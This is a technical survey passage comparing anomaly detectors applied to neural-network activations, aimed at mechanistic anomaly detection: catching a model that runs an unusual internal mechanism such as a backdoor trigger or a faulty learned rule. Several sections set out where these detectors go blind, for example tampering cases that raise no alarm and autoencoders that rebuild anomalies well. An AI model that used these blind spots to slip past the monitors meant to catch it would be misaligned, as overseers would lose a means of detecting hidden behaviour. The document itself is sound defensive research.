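Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this idea to detect DNA from unfamiliar bacteria. The likelihood under their generative model depended heavily on a sequence's share of the bases G and C, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a sequence is new. They therefore trained a background model on sequences with typically 10% to 20% of the bases randomly replaced, which destroyed most of the meaningful patterns but kept the general composition. Using the ratio of the two models' likelihoods raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755.

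The result depends on the background model, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) compares four ways of altering CIFAR-10 images to train a background model. With house numbers as the anomalies, three of the resulting ratios had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.95, but the fourth had an AUROC of 0.05, which means it almost always ranked house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images. One of the three successful ratios also varied with brightness, from an AUROC of 0.995 when the house numbers had a fifth of their original brightness to 0.312 when they were 1.8 times as bright. A developer would have no examples of an unforeseen mechanism on which to test the choice of background.

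## What does reconstruction error on activations add?

The Mahalanobis distance cannot use directions in which the trusted activations never vary, although a new mechanism may appear there. To cover those directions, a developer can train a model to compress and reconstruct trusted activations, then use its reconstruction error on each new activation vector as the anomaly score. Because the model's capacity is limited, it learns only patterns that recur in the trusted data, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar patterns poorly.

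### Principal components

The simplest compressor, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the k directions in which the trusted data vary most. If lⱼ is a point's offset from the trusted mean along direction j, and λⱼ is the variance in that direction, the point has two scores:

T² = Σ lⱼ² / λⱼ over the k directions kept,

SPE = Σ lⱼ² over the directions discarded.

Hotelling's T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance within the main subspace. The squared prediction error (SPE) is the squared distance from that subspace, which equals the squared reconstruction error. Unlike T², SPE is not divided by variance.

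In the earlier example, a predictor had activations for "diamond present" and "camera shows diamond", each with variance 1, and their correlation was 0.95. Suppose a third activation, "old recording playing", is always 0 on the trusted data. The direction of greatest variance is then (1, 1, 0), with variance 1.95. If PCA keeps only that direction, thresholds of 6.6 for T² and 0.33 for SPE each give a 1% false positive rate.

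| Activations | What happened | T² | SPE | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0) | An unusually bright diamond | 16.4 | 0 | T² only |
| (0.7, −0.7, 0) | The camera fails to show a diamond that is there | 0 | 0.98 | SPE only |
| (1, 1, 2) | A recording plays while the diamond is there | 1.0 | 4 | SPE only |
| (1, 1, 0) | Tampering that also misleads the predictor | 1.0 | 0 | None |

The Mahalanobis distance would have to leave out the third activation, and the third row would then look normal.

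SPE separates the broken relation from the bright diamond, but a real layer has many more discarded directions. If there are 1,000, each with variance 0.05, the SPE of normal inputs averages 50 with a standard deviation of 2.2. The broken relation in the second row would add less than 1 to the SPE and would probably go unnoticed.

SPE also doesn't measure variation within the main subspace. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that PCA reconstructs some points perfectly no matter how far they lie from the training data. This holds for any combination of the directions PCA keeps, because projecting it onto the subspace leaves it unchanged. In the example, (400, 400, 0) has an SPE of 0, but its T² is over 160,000, so a detector that uses both scores would still catch it.

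### Autoencoders that rebuild anomalies

An autoencoder replaces the fixed projection with two neural networks. An encoder g turns an input x into a short code, and a decoder h turns the code back into a full-length vector. Training minimises the average of ‖x − h(g(x))‖² over normal data, and the anomaly score of a new input is its own value of ‖x − h(g(x))‖². In *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022), an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits rebuilt a picture of a shoe with an error of 0.062, while the next highest error was 0.022.

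A linear autoencoder at its optimum learns the same subspace as PCA, so it has the same blind spot. Nonlinear autoencoders can share it. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bouman and Heskes suggest that few of these units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network acts like a linear one there and may reconstruct distant points well. In their small examples, this was less common with sigmoid units, whose output levels off, but the networks also reconstructed points in the gap between two normal clusters.

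They then trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. When they decoded a point outside the area that the training digits occupied, they got an image that resembled none of the three. The autoencoder rebuilt this image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47. They had searched for this failure, and whether it appeared depended on the digits, the random starting weights and the stage of training. A developer without examples of anomalies would have trouble telling a good training run from a bad one. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such points before relying on a detector. This search matters most if another system might also look for them.

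Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe a related failure that they call "join blindness". Suppose the trusted data involve two mechanisms that never operate together, each with its own activation. Every trusted point then has the form (t, 0) or (0, t). A linear compressor that rebuilds both kinds must keep the whole plane, so it also rebuilds (3, 3) perfectly, although that combination is new. A nonlinear compressor could learn just the two lines, which would give (3, 3) a squared error of 9, but ordinary training doesn't penalise it for learning more than the lines. A compressor with too little capacity may instead keep only what the normal groups share, and then it rebuilds normal inputs badly.

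Both problems can affect the same detector. With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, enlarging the autoencoder's code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, but the larger autoencoder still rebuilt the digit 1 well, apparently because a 1 lies close to the range that covers the three normal digits.

In a test with blurred, noisy, rainy and underwater images, a plain autoencoder had an average AUROC of only 0.504 because it copied almost everything it was given. The peak signal-to-noise ratio of its reconstructions (higher means less error) was 63.0 decibels on clean images and 62.7 on strongly blurred ones.

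Yamaç and colleagues improved the result by showing the autoencoder altered copies of normal images. If s is the clean image, s̃ the altered copy and ŝ the output for that copy, they add the loss

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃)),

where d is a distance and α is a positive constant. The first term draws the output towards the clean image, and the second penalises an output that stays too close to the altered one. The average AUROC rose to 0.929, and detection improved greatly on rain and underwater images even though training included neither. However, their guarantee covers only the alterations sampled in training, and for activations nobody knows which alterations would resemble an unforeseen mechanism.

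### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes, and a penalty during training pulls these distributions towards a standard Gaussian. An and Cho proposed in 2015 to detect anomalies by their low "reconstruction probability". The detector encodes x, draws L codes z₁, …, z_L from the resulting distribution, and decodes each into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every element of x. The anomaly score is

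−(1/L) Σ log p(x | z_l).

With a Gaussian decoder, each element adds (x − μ)²/2σ² + log σ, plus a constant, to the score. An error of 2 makes the first term 0.5 if σ is 2, but 8 if σ is 0.5. The score therefore gives less weight to errors in elements that are hard to predict, whereas plain squared error weights all elements equally.

Reconstruction error does not measure how far the code lies from the usual codes, a distance that corresponds to T². For a one-number code with mean m and variance v, the training penalty is ½(m² + v − 1 − log v). Adding this penalty to the score would make distant codes count as unusual.

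A VAE can also reconstruct anomalies better than normal data if the anomalies are simpler. In Yamaç and colleagues' test, the VAE's reconstruction fidelity rose from 27.6 decibels on clean images to 37.0 on the most strongly blurred ones, which means the squared error fell to about a ninth. Blurred images lack the fine detail that the VAE reproduced poorly. Its AUROC averaged 0.133 over seven blur tests, so it usually ranked the blurred images as more normal than the clean ones. On language-model activations, the VAE detector that Keenan and colleagues used as a baseline had an AUROC between 0.365 and 0.976, depending on the backdoor and the amount of training. An unusual mechanism could also produce simpler activations than normal processing, for example if a trigger caused the same reply regardless of the rest of the prompt.

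### Three scores from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code much longer than its input, but only a few entries, called features, are active for any one input. In a common design, the code is z = ReLU(Wx + b) and the rebuilt activation vector is x̂ = Dz. Training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where the second term keeps most features at zero. Other designs keep the k largest features and set the rest to zero. Researchers use SAEs mainly for interpretation, because single features often correspond to recognisable concepts.

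An SAE provides three anomaly scores: its reconstruction error, the number of active features that never fired on trusted data, and the distance between the input's features and the trusted average. Suppose an SAE for a layer with four activations has features for "diamond", "camera image" and "old recording", each matching one of the first three activations. On trusted data the first two features average 2 and the third never fires.

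| Activations | Reconstruction error | Features new to the trusted data | Squared feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The first input contains a concept absent from the trusted data, the second produces activity that no feature represents, and the third activates familiar features at unusual strengths.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine two of these ideas in one score:

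‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median error on the SAE's training data and pᵢ is how often feature i fired there. A feature that fired once in 1,000 examples gets a weight of 6.9, and one that fired half the time gets 0. A feature that never fired would get an infinite weight, so a detector using trusted data to estimate pᵢ would need to set a minimum.

A small language model and its SAEs were trained on the same simple, typo-free stories. When every word in a test story had a typo, nearly 30% more features fired in one of the middle layers. Typos are often harmless, so a count of active features can raise false alarms. But the extra features may reflect a real change in processing. In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, typos also activated extra features, and typos in 5% of a benchmark's words lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%.

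### Broad and trusted training data

According to *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), existing SAEs for large models were trained on the same kind of broad, general-purpose data as the models themselves. If such an SAE has a low reconstruction error, the activations resemble those the model produces on some kind of text, though perhaps not on any trusted example. A broad SAE may well have features for forgery or hacking, and would then reconstruct the activations for a plan to fake a camera image with low error.

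If the SAE in the table had been trained only on trusted data, nothing in its training would have led it to learn the "old recording" feature. The first input would then have a reconstruction error of 1, and its two other scores would be 0. Reconstruction error therefore suits an SAE trained on trusted data, while counting new features requires a broad SAE that has learned concepts missing from the trusted data. A detector built on a broad SAE can still use trusted data to decide which features are normal. For instance, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses pre-trained SAEs to record which features are strongest at each layer, and detects out-of-domain inputs from these patterns.

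The SAEs may also have had no feature for whatever fine-tuning added, because Johnston and colleagues used SAEs trained on the original language model, before fine-tuning gave it the faulty "Bob" rule. Jenner had proposed testing SAEs by how much simple anomaly detectors improve when they use SAE features. In this case they did not improve. Counting new features gave an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and the two detectors' results correlated at 0.99 across datasets and layers.

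*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAEs trained only on activations from safe inputs can detect unsafe ones. One method sorts the safe examples into clusters by their features, keeps only the features that fire most often, and measures a new input's distance from the nearest cluster centre. Another method adapts the SAE to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error to detect unsafe inputs.

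| Language model | Feature distance | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 |

Reconstruction error beat feature distance on four of the six models, but it led the Mahalanobis distance by at most 0.004 on three of the six and trailed it slightly on Llama. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored at least 0.972 on every model. The first method keeps only common features, so it leaves out features that never fired on safe data, which Johnston and colleagues counted. Unsafe requests also differ from safe ones in content, so these results show little about whether either score detects an unusual mechanism behind an ordinary request.

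In image classifiers, unfamiliar inputs often activate familiar features. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) found that images of new classes activated the main features of whichever known class the model assigned them to, but more weakly and in different proportions. Counting new features could miss such images, so their detector compares the proportions. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, it also accepted 41.0% of images from new classes, compared with 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. However, its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.873 against 0.876.

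In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on each of several layers and measured the angle between an image's features and the average features for its predicted class. On the same type of classifier, this method's average AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the Mahalanobis distance. Most of the gain came from textures, handwritten digits, clothing and medical images. On the other four datasets, which contain more ordinary photographs, the gain was between 0.004 and 0.013.

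### What a sparse autoencoder's error contains

SAEs leave some reconstruction error even on ordinary text, so a large error is not a clear warning. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that, for most layers of the language models they studied, a linear function of the activations explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Linear functions also explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself, which suggests that the SAEs were missing whole groups of directions.

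Larger SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones. A threshold on the raw error would therefore keep flagging ordinary passages that are hard to reconstruct, and a larger SAE would not necessarily fix this. A developer could instead use trusted data to learn to predict the error from the activations, and flag only inputs whose error is much larger than predicted. This would help only if the unusual mechanism did not also raise the predicted error.

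Reconstruction error can also depend on the length of the activation vector. In an SAE without bias terms, doubling every activation doubles the features and the reconstructed vector, so the squared error quadruples even though the activation vector's direction is unchanged. Dividing the squared error by the vector's squared length removes this effect, but has the same drawback as scaling the vectors before computing a Mahalanobis distance.

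Engels and colleagues found that the part of the SAE error that isn't linearly predictable stayed roughly constant in some middle layers as the SAEs grew. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it less accurately than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and learned features that were harder to interpret. Both parts affected the language model's predictions in proportion to their size, so a detector that uses only SAE features discards activity that influences the output.

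How much a detector loses without reconstruction error depends on where the anomalies appear. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) used SAEs to reconstruct the residuals from which an image anomaly detector computes its scores. Without the SAEs' reconstruction error, the detector kept 95.95% of its original AUROC on average over 40 categories of images. This percentage understates the loss because chance gives an AUROC of 0.5. For example, a detector that fell from 0.98 to 0.94 would keep about 96% of its AUROC but lose about 8% of its advantage over chance.

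## How do nearest-neighbour, one-class and isolation methods compare?

A single Gaussian fitted to clustered data also covers the gaps between clusters. Several older detectors avoid this problem by comparing a new activation vector with individual trusted examples or by drawing a boundary around those examples. Each method assumes something different about normal data, so two methods can disagree about the same point.

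### How each method computes its score

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score is the distance from a vector z to z₍ₖ₎, its k-th closest trusted example:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

A single threshold on this distance assumes that normal data are about equally dense everywhere. With a small k, one stray trusted example can make a nearby anomaly look normal, while a large k makes small normal groups look anomalous. In a group of 20, for example, every member's 50th neighbour lies outside the group. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied the score to image classifiers, using k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 training images per class.

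The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, allows density to vary from place to place, but assumes that a normal point is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours. If N(z) is the set of the k nearest trusted examples, then

reach(z, o) = max(r_k(o), ‖z − o‖),

density(z) = 1 / (average of reach(z, o) over o in N(z)),

LOF(z) = (average of density(o) over o in N(z)) / density(z).

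A score near 1 is normal, and a score of 4 means the neighbours are four times as densely surrounded as the point. The parameter k sets the size of the local neighbourhood.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM), from work by Schölkopf and colleagues around 2000, draws a boundary around most of the trusted data. Its anomaly score is

ρ − Σ αᵢ K(z, zᵢ), with K(z, zᵢ) = exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

Training chooses the offset ρ and the weights αᵢ, most of which are usually zero. The parameter ν caps the share of trusted examples that can fall outside the boundary, and σ sets how far each example's influence reaches. The method assumes that one value of σ suits all the normal data. Support vector data description (SVDD) instead fits the smallest sphere that holds most of the data, and Dietterich notes that SVDD works well only with this Gaussian form of K.

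*Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) replaced the kernel K with a neural network φ. Its method, Deep SVDD, trains φ to map normal examples close to a fixed centre c, and scores an example z by its squared distance from that centre, ‖φ(z) − c‖². This assumes that a network trained this way will map anomalies further from c.

An isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed in 2008, measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest. Each tree starts with a random sample of ψ trusted examples. The algorithm picks one activation at random, cuts at a random value between its minimum and maximum, and repeats this on both sides until every example is alone. If h(z) is the average number of cuts on the path to z, the score is

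s(z) = 2^(−h(z)/c(ψ)), with c(ψ) = 2(1 + ½ + … + 1/(ψ − 1)) − 2(ψ − 1)/ψ.

A point at the typical depth c(ψ) scores 0.5, and one isolated by fewer cuts scores closer to 1. With the common setting ψ = 256, c(ψ) is about 10.2. The method assumes that anomalies are few and have unusual values of individual activations.

### Two clusters and two new points

Suppose a single activation has the trusted values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which form a tight cluster, and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which form a loose one. A new input with the value 4 lies between the clusters. Another with the value 1 lies just outside the tight cluster, but its distance from the nearest trusted value is six times that cluster's usual spacing.

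*RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) gives an exact formula for a point's average depth in an isolation forest on one-dimensional data. The formula assumes infinitely many trees, each grown on the whole sample, including the point to be scored. Each gap between adjacent values adds its length divided by the distance from the scored point to the gap's far end. For the value 4, the gaps on the right add 1 + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕ + ⅙ = 1.95 and those on the left add 1.10, so the average depth is 3.05.

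The table uses k = 2, σ = 1 and ν = 1. With ν = 1, all the weights αᵢ are equal, so the one-class SVM ranks points by their average similarity to the trusted examples. The table gives 1 minus that average. A point counts as flagged if its score exceeds a threshold set just above the highest score among the trusted examples.

| Method | Score at 4 | Score at 1 | Highest trusted score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
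| Single Gaussian, squared distance | 0.0006 | 0.59 | 2.1 | Neither |
| k-NN | 3.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 4 |
| LOF | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.25 | Both |
| One-class SVM | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 4 |
| Isolation forest | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | Neither |

The Gaussian rates 4 as the most normal value because the trusted mean is 4.1. The k-NN score fails to flag the value 1 because its distance of 0.7 is small compared with the spacing of the loose cluster. LOF compares that distance with the spacing of the tight cluster and gives 1 the highest score. The isolation forest ranks both new points above nine of the ten trusted values, but it ranks the trusted value 10 higher still because a point at the end of the range takes few cuts to separate.

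These results depend on the parameters. With k = 5, every trusted value's fifth-nearest neighbour is in the other cluster, at least 5.6 away. The fifth-nearest neighbour of 4, the point in the gap, is only 3.8 away, so k-NN ranks 4 as more normal than all the trusted data. Raising σ to 10 has the same effect on the one-class SVM, which then behaves much like a single Gaussian.

Szalai and Horváth ran a larger version of the test in two dimensions, with a dense cloud, a sparse cloud and a ring of anomalies around the dense one. LOF had an AUROC of 1.000, the isolation forest 0.961 and k-NN 0.846. When the anomalies instead formed one tight cluster, the isolation forest reached 0.956, while LOF fell to 0.365 and k-NN to 0.002. The detectors' reference data included the anomalies, so each anomaly had many close neighbours. A detector whose reference data contained only trusted examples would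 not have that problem.

### What many dimensions do to the scores

Differences in the lengths of activation vectors distort both k-NN and Mahalanobis distances. Sun and colleagues found that normal images had longer activation vectors than foreign images, so the vectors of normal images could lie far apart. Dividing each vector by its length lowered k-NN's acceptance rate for foreign images by 61 percentage points, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images.

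Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. If two vectors each have 1,000 independent activations with variance 1, the distance between them is usually within about 2 of 44.7. An unusual mechanism that moves a single activation by five standard deviations raises the typical distance only to 45.0, which is hard to detect. LOF then divides one nearly constant number by another. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the effect is milder, but the directions that vary most still dominate the distance. Dietterich points out that a duplicated feature counts twice. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this.

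The one-class SVM becomes very sensitive to the kernel width σ. With σ = 1, the similarity of two such vectors is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so every new vector looks completely unlike the trusted data. With σ = 32, the similarity is about 0.37 for nearly every pair.

An isolation forest splits the data on one activation at a time. With 1,000 activations and ten cuts per path, an input's path would test the activation that reveals the mechanism in only about one tree in 100. The cuts are also parallel to the axes, so rotating the data changes the scores, and an anomaly is harder to isolate when two activations each have ordinary values but the relation between them is broken. Szalai and Horváth's method, RIFT, avoids such cuts by using distances along the shortest tree that links all the points. However, its average AUROC on the smaller datasets in ADBench, a standard collection, was 0.753, compared with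 0.756 for the isolation forest.

Deep SVDD has a different problem, because it can minimise its training loss without learning anything. Suppose the network is φ(z) = wz + b and the centre is 1. Setting w = 0 and b = 1 places every input at the centre, so the training loss and every anomaly score are zero. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues reduced the risk of this collapse by removing constant terms like b, avoiding units whose output levels off, and fixing the centre before training. An activation that always equals 1 on the trusted data could still replace b, and the detector would then respond only to changes in that activation.

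Sun and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same CIFAR-10 network, trained to group images of the same class together. The average AUROC was 0.979 for k-NN, 0.935 for LOF, 0.770 for the isolation forest and 0.652 for the one-class SVM. On an ImageNet network trained in the same way, k-NN accepted 38.5% of out-of-distribution images, compared with 63.2% for a method that fits a Gaussian to each class. Using only 1% of the training images as neighbours, with k lowered to 10, raised k-NN's rate to 39.2%, so k-NN may not need a very large trusted set.

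In a newer test, a Gaussian method usually did better than k-NN. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to belong to none of its 1,000 classes. They tried 21 detectors, including k-NN, on eight classifiers. The Gaussian method, Mahalanobis distance on vectors scaled to equal length, did best on six of the eight, so scaling may account for part of k-NN's earlier lead over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The best combination of detector and classifier still accepted 64.4% of these images.

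### No method wins everywhere

*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest current comparison, covering 14 methods on 2,446 tabular datasets. The methods trained only on normal examples, as in online detection. The table gives each method's average rank among the 14, where lower is better. The ranks use the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more than AUROC does on how many alarms are false.

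| Datasets | Anomalies | k-NN | LOF | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OddBench | Real events such as fraud and faults | 6.76 | 6.86 | 6.42 | 8.43 |
| OvRBench | Examples from other classes | 6.51 | 6.97 | 6.97 | 7.99 |
| SynBench | Simulated | 6.77 | 4.92 | 10.77 | 12.02 |

Among these four methods, a different one came first in each group. The best two overall were OutFormer, a network pre-trained to detect outliers in new datasets without further training, and an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures. OutFormer had an average rank of 1.34 on simulated data from Gaussian mixtures, but 6.76 where the researchers had created anomalies by breaking or reversing causal links between variables. A method that predicts each variable from the others had the opposite pattern, with ranks of 8.40 and 3.10. The causal anomalies need not have extreme values, which makes them the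 closest of the simulated types to a mechanistic anomaly, although the altered mechanism is in the data and not in a model.

The methods rank in a different order on ADBench. Szalai and Horváth report average AUROCs of 0.756 for the isolation forest, 0.748 for k-NN, 0.734 for the one-class SVM and 0.648 for LOF, whereas LOF ranked well above the isolation forest across Ding and colleagues' datasets. Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench mostly contains outliers that stand out in many features at once, like random noise, and such outliers suit methods that measure overall distance. Scores also vary widely between datasets. On the musk dataset, the isolation forest scored 1.000 and k-NN 0.756, while on vowels, k-NN scored 0.969 and the isolation forest 0.755.

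Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, question whether such averages mean much. They built a trivial detector that counts how many of an example's features fall outside the middle 90% of the training values. It cannot detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal data, yet it ranked second of five on ADBench, slightly ahead of Deep SVDD and the one-class SVM, though the differences were not statistically significant. They recommend choosing methods by the type of anomaly. In ADBench's controlled tests, LOF did best on local anomalies and k-NN on global ones. Someone looking for an unforeseen mechanism does not know which type of anomaly it will produce, so running both methods is safer than choosing the one with the better average.

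### When these methods are a fair baseline for mechanisms

Running one of these detectors on activations is a fair test of mechanistic anomaly detection if the unusual mechanism produces activations in a region where trusted examples are rare. That region can lie within the trusted range. In the earlier example of two mechanisms that never operate together on trusted data, PCA reconstructed the new combination (3, 3) perfectly, but k-NN can detect it because it is 3 away from the nearest possible trusted point.

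In an experiment with known anomalies, a developer can train a classifier on labelled activations to check whether they contain the information needed to detect the anomalies. If the classifier succeeds and k-NN fails, the information is present but the distance measure gives it too little weight. If both fail, changing the distance measure is unlikely to help. *MOOD* (2026) reports a result close to this second case for networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, and probes trained with labels averaged only about 0.54.

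Harmless novelty can occupy a region of its own too, so a fair test should include unfamiliar inputs that the model handles in the usual way. One way to reduce false alarms on such inputs is to run the same detectors on attribution features, which estimate how much each component affects the output. For a component with activation z and trusted mean z̄, a simple estimate is

(z − z̄) × ∂f/∂z,

where the derivative measures how strongly the output f responds to a small change in z.

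Suppose f = a + b + 0·g, where g responds to a guard's uniform and has no effect on the output. On trusted data, a varies around 0, while b and g are always 0. A new guard gives the activations (a, b, g) = (1, 0, 3), and an unusual mechanism gives (0, 3, 0). Both are 3 away from the nearest possible trusted activations. Their attribution features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), so k-NN on these features flags only the unusual mechanism.

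The estimate is less reliable when the output does not respond linearly. If a component has pushed the output to a level where small changes in the component barely affect it, the derivative is near zero even though removing the component would change the answer. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated how replacing each attention head's activations with their average would affect a language model's preference for "Yes" over "No". LOF had an average AUROC of about 0.85 both on these estimated effects and on ordinary activations.

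## How well do these detectors find a known second mechanism?

Researchers can test whether a detector responds to mechanisms by training a model to answer in two different ways and checking whether the detector flags the switch. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the original quirky models, which use a correct rule for a character named Alice and a faulty one for a character named Bob. The faulty rules often give the right answer, and on those questions the model produces the same output for both characters but uses a different rule to reach it.

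### The quirky-model test

Bob follows a different rule in each task. For example, when judging whether a sum is correct, he adds one to the leading digit of the true result, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to Alice's easiest questions and tested it on both characters' hardest questions. The average AUROC was 0.95, but the detector could have told the characters apart by their names.

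Johnston and colleagues use 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names in their version. The trusted data contain easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contain hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task. The table gives average AUROCs for online detectors, after combining the scores from different layers.

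| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| LOF on attribution features | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Density under a normalizing flow | – | 0.581 |
| Probe trained to recognise misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
| Change in the answer when the prompt suggests "no" | 0.506 | – |

These averages combine very different results for arithmetic and the other tasks. The next table gives the LOF results for activations and for attribution features, which estimate how much each attention head affects the answer. The first row is the average over addition, subtraction, multiplication and modular addition.

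| Task | Bob's rule | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Depends on the operation | 0.998 | 0.935 | 0.980 | 0.930 |
| Is a city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is positive | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Does a city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
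| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for words such as "not" | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Is an answer to a science question right? | Yes if it appears in the accompanying passage | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |
| Is a review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |

Some of the poor results occurred because Llama never learned to answer differently for the two characters on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. The Llama averages include these tasks. Without them, the average for the Mahalanobis distance rises from 0.741 to 0.857. The science task was also extremely imbalanced, because more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and more than 99% were "false" in the test data.

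However, Llama did learn both rules for city populations and reviews, where the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.491 and 0.541 respectively. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging, because a model can evidently develop clearly different behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

One of the best results is suspect. LOF separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on modular addition with an AUROC of 0.999, even though Mistral had failed to learn Bob's rule for that task. Fine-tuning included all 32 names, so the model may have learned to group the names without using the groups to choose its answers. LOF would then have detected a difference in activations that had little effect on the output.

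Detection worked even when Bob's answer was no different. For LOF on Mistral's activations, the average AUROC was 0.841 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.807 where they disagree. A mechanistic anomaly detector should achieve this, but so could a detector that only recognised the type of name.

### Why detectors fail on the same tasks

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across many combinations of task and layer. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of LOF on the same activations, 0.99 with that of a count of new sparse-autoencoder features, and only 0.60 with that of LOF on attribution features. Activation-based detectors therefore succeed and fail on the same tasks, but they may not flag the same inputs, since two detectors with an AUROC of 0.8 could make different mistakes.

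The tasks where detection worked were mostly those where Alice's and Bob's activations had clearly different averages. EleutherAI measured this separation at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations).

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The Mahalanobis distance should behave roughly this way. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent activations, each with variance 1. The squared distance of a normal input from the trusted mean then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. If S is 0.01, the average for Bob's inputs is only about 41 higher, which gives an AUROC of about 0.62. If S is 0.1, it is about 410 higher, and the AUROC exceeds 0.99.

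Even at S = 0.01, the two averages in this example are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line between them, so a probe trained on labelled examples could separate the characters almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance does badly because it also includes variation in the other 4,095 directions, which doesn't help distinguish the characters. Without examples of Bob, a developer does not know which direction to use.

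EleutherAI found that separation in the activations explained only about 9% of the variation in separation in the outputs. A model's outputs can therefore change a lot without a large change in its average activations.

In 2024, EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the city-population task along the directions in which they varied most. In layer 16, the first direction separated normal from anomalous examples, and the second separated the easy trusted questions from the hard questions with Alice-like names. EleutherAI suggested that the second direction might track the logarithm of the city's population, since questions about smaller cities count as harder. It might also track the answer, because Alice's answers were all "yes" on the easy questions and all "no" on the hard ones.

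A detector that measures overall distance combines these two directions into one score. Suppose each has variance 1 on the trusted data and hard questions lie 3 units away along the second. A threshold on the squared distance that flags 1% of easy questions would then flag about 55% of hard ones, even when the model uses Alice's rule. The AUROCs in these experiments don't count these false alarms because they compare hard questions only with other hard questions.

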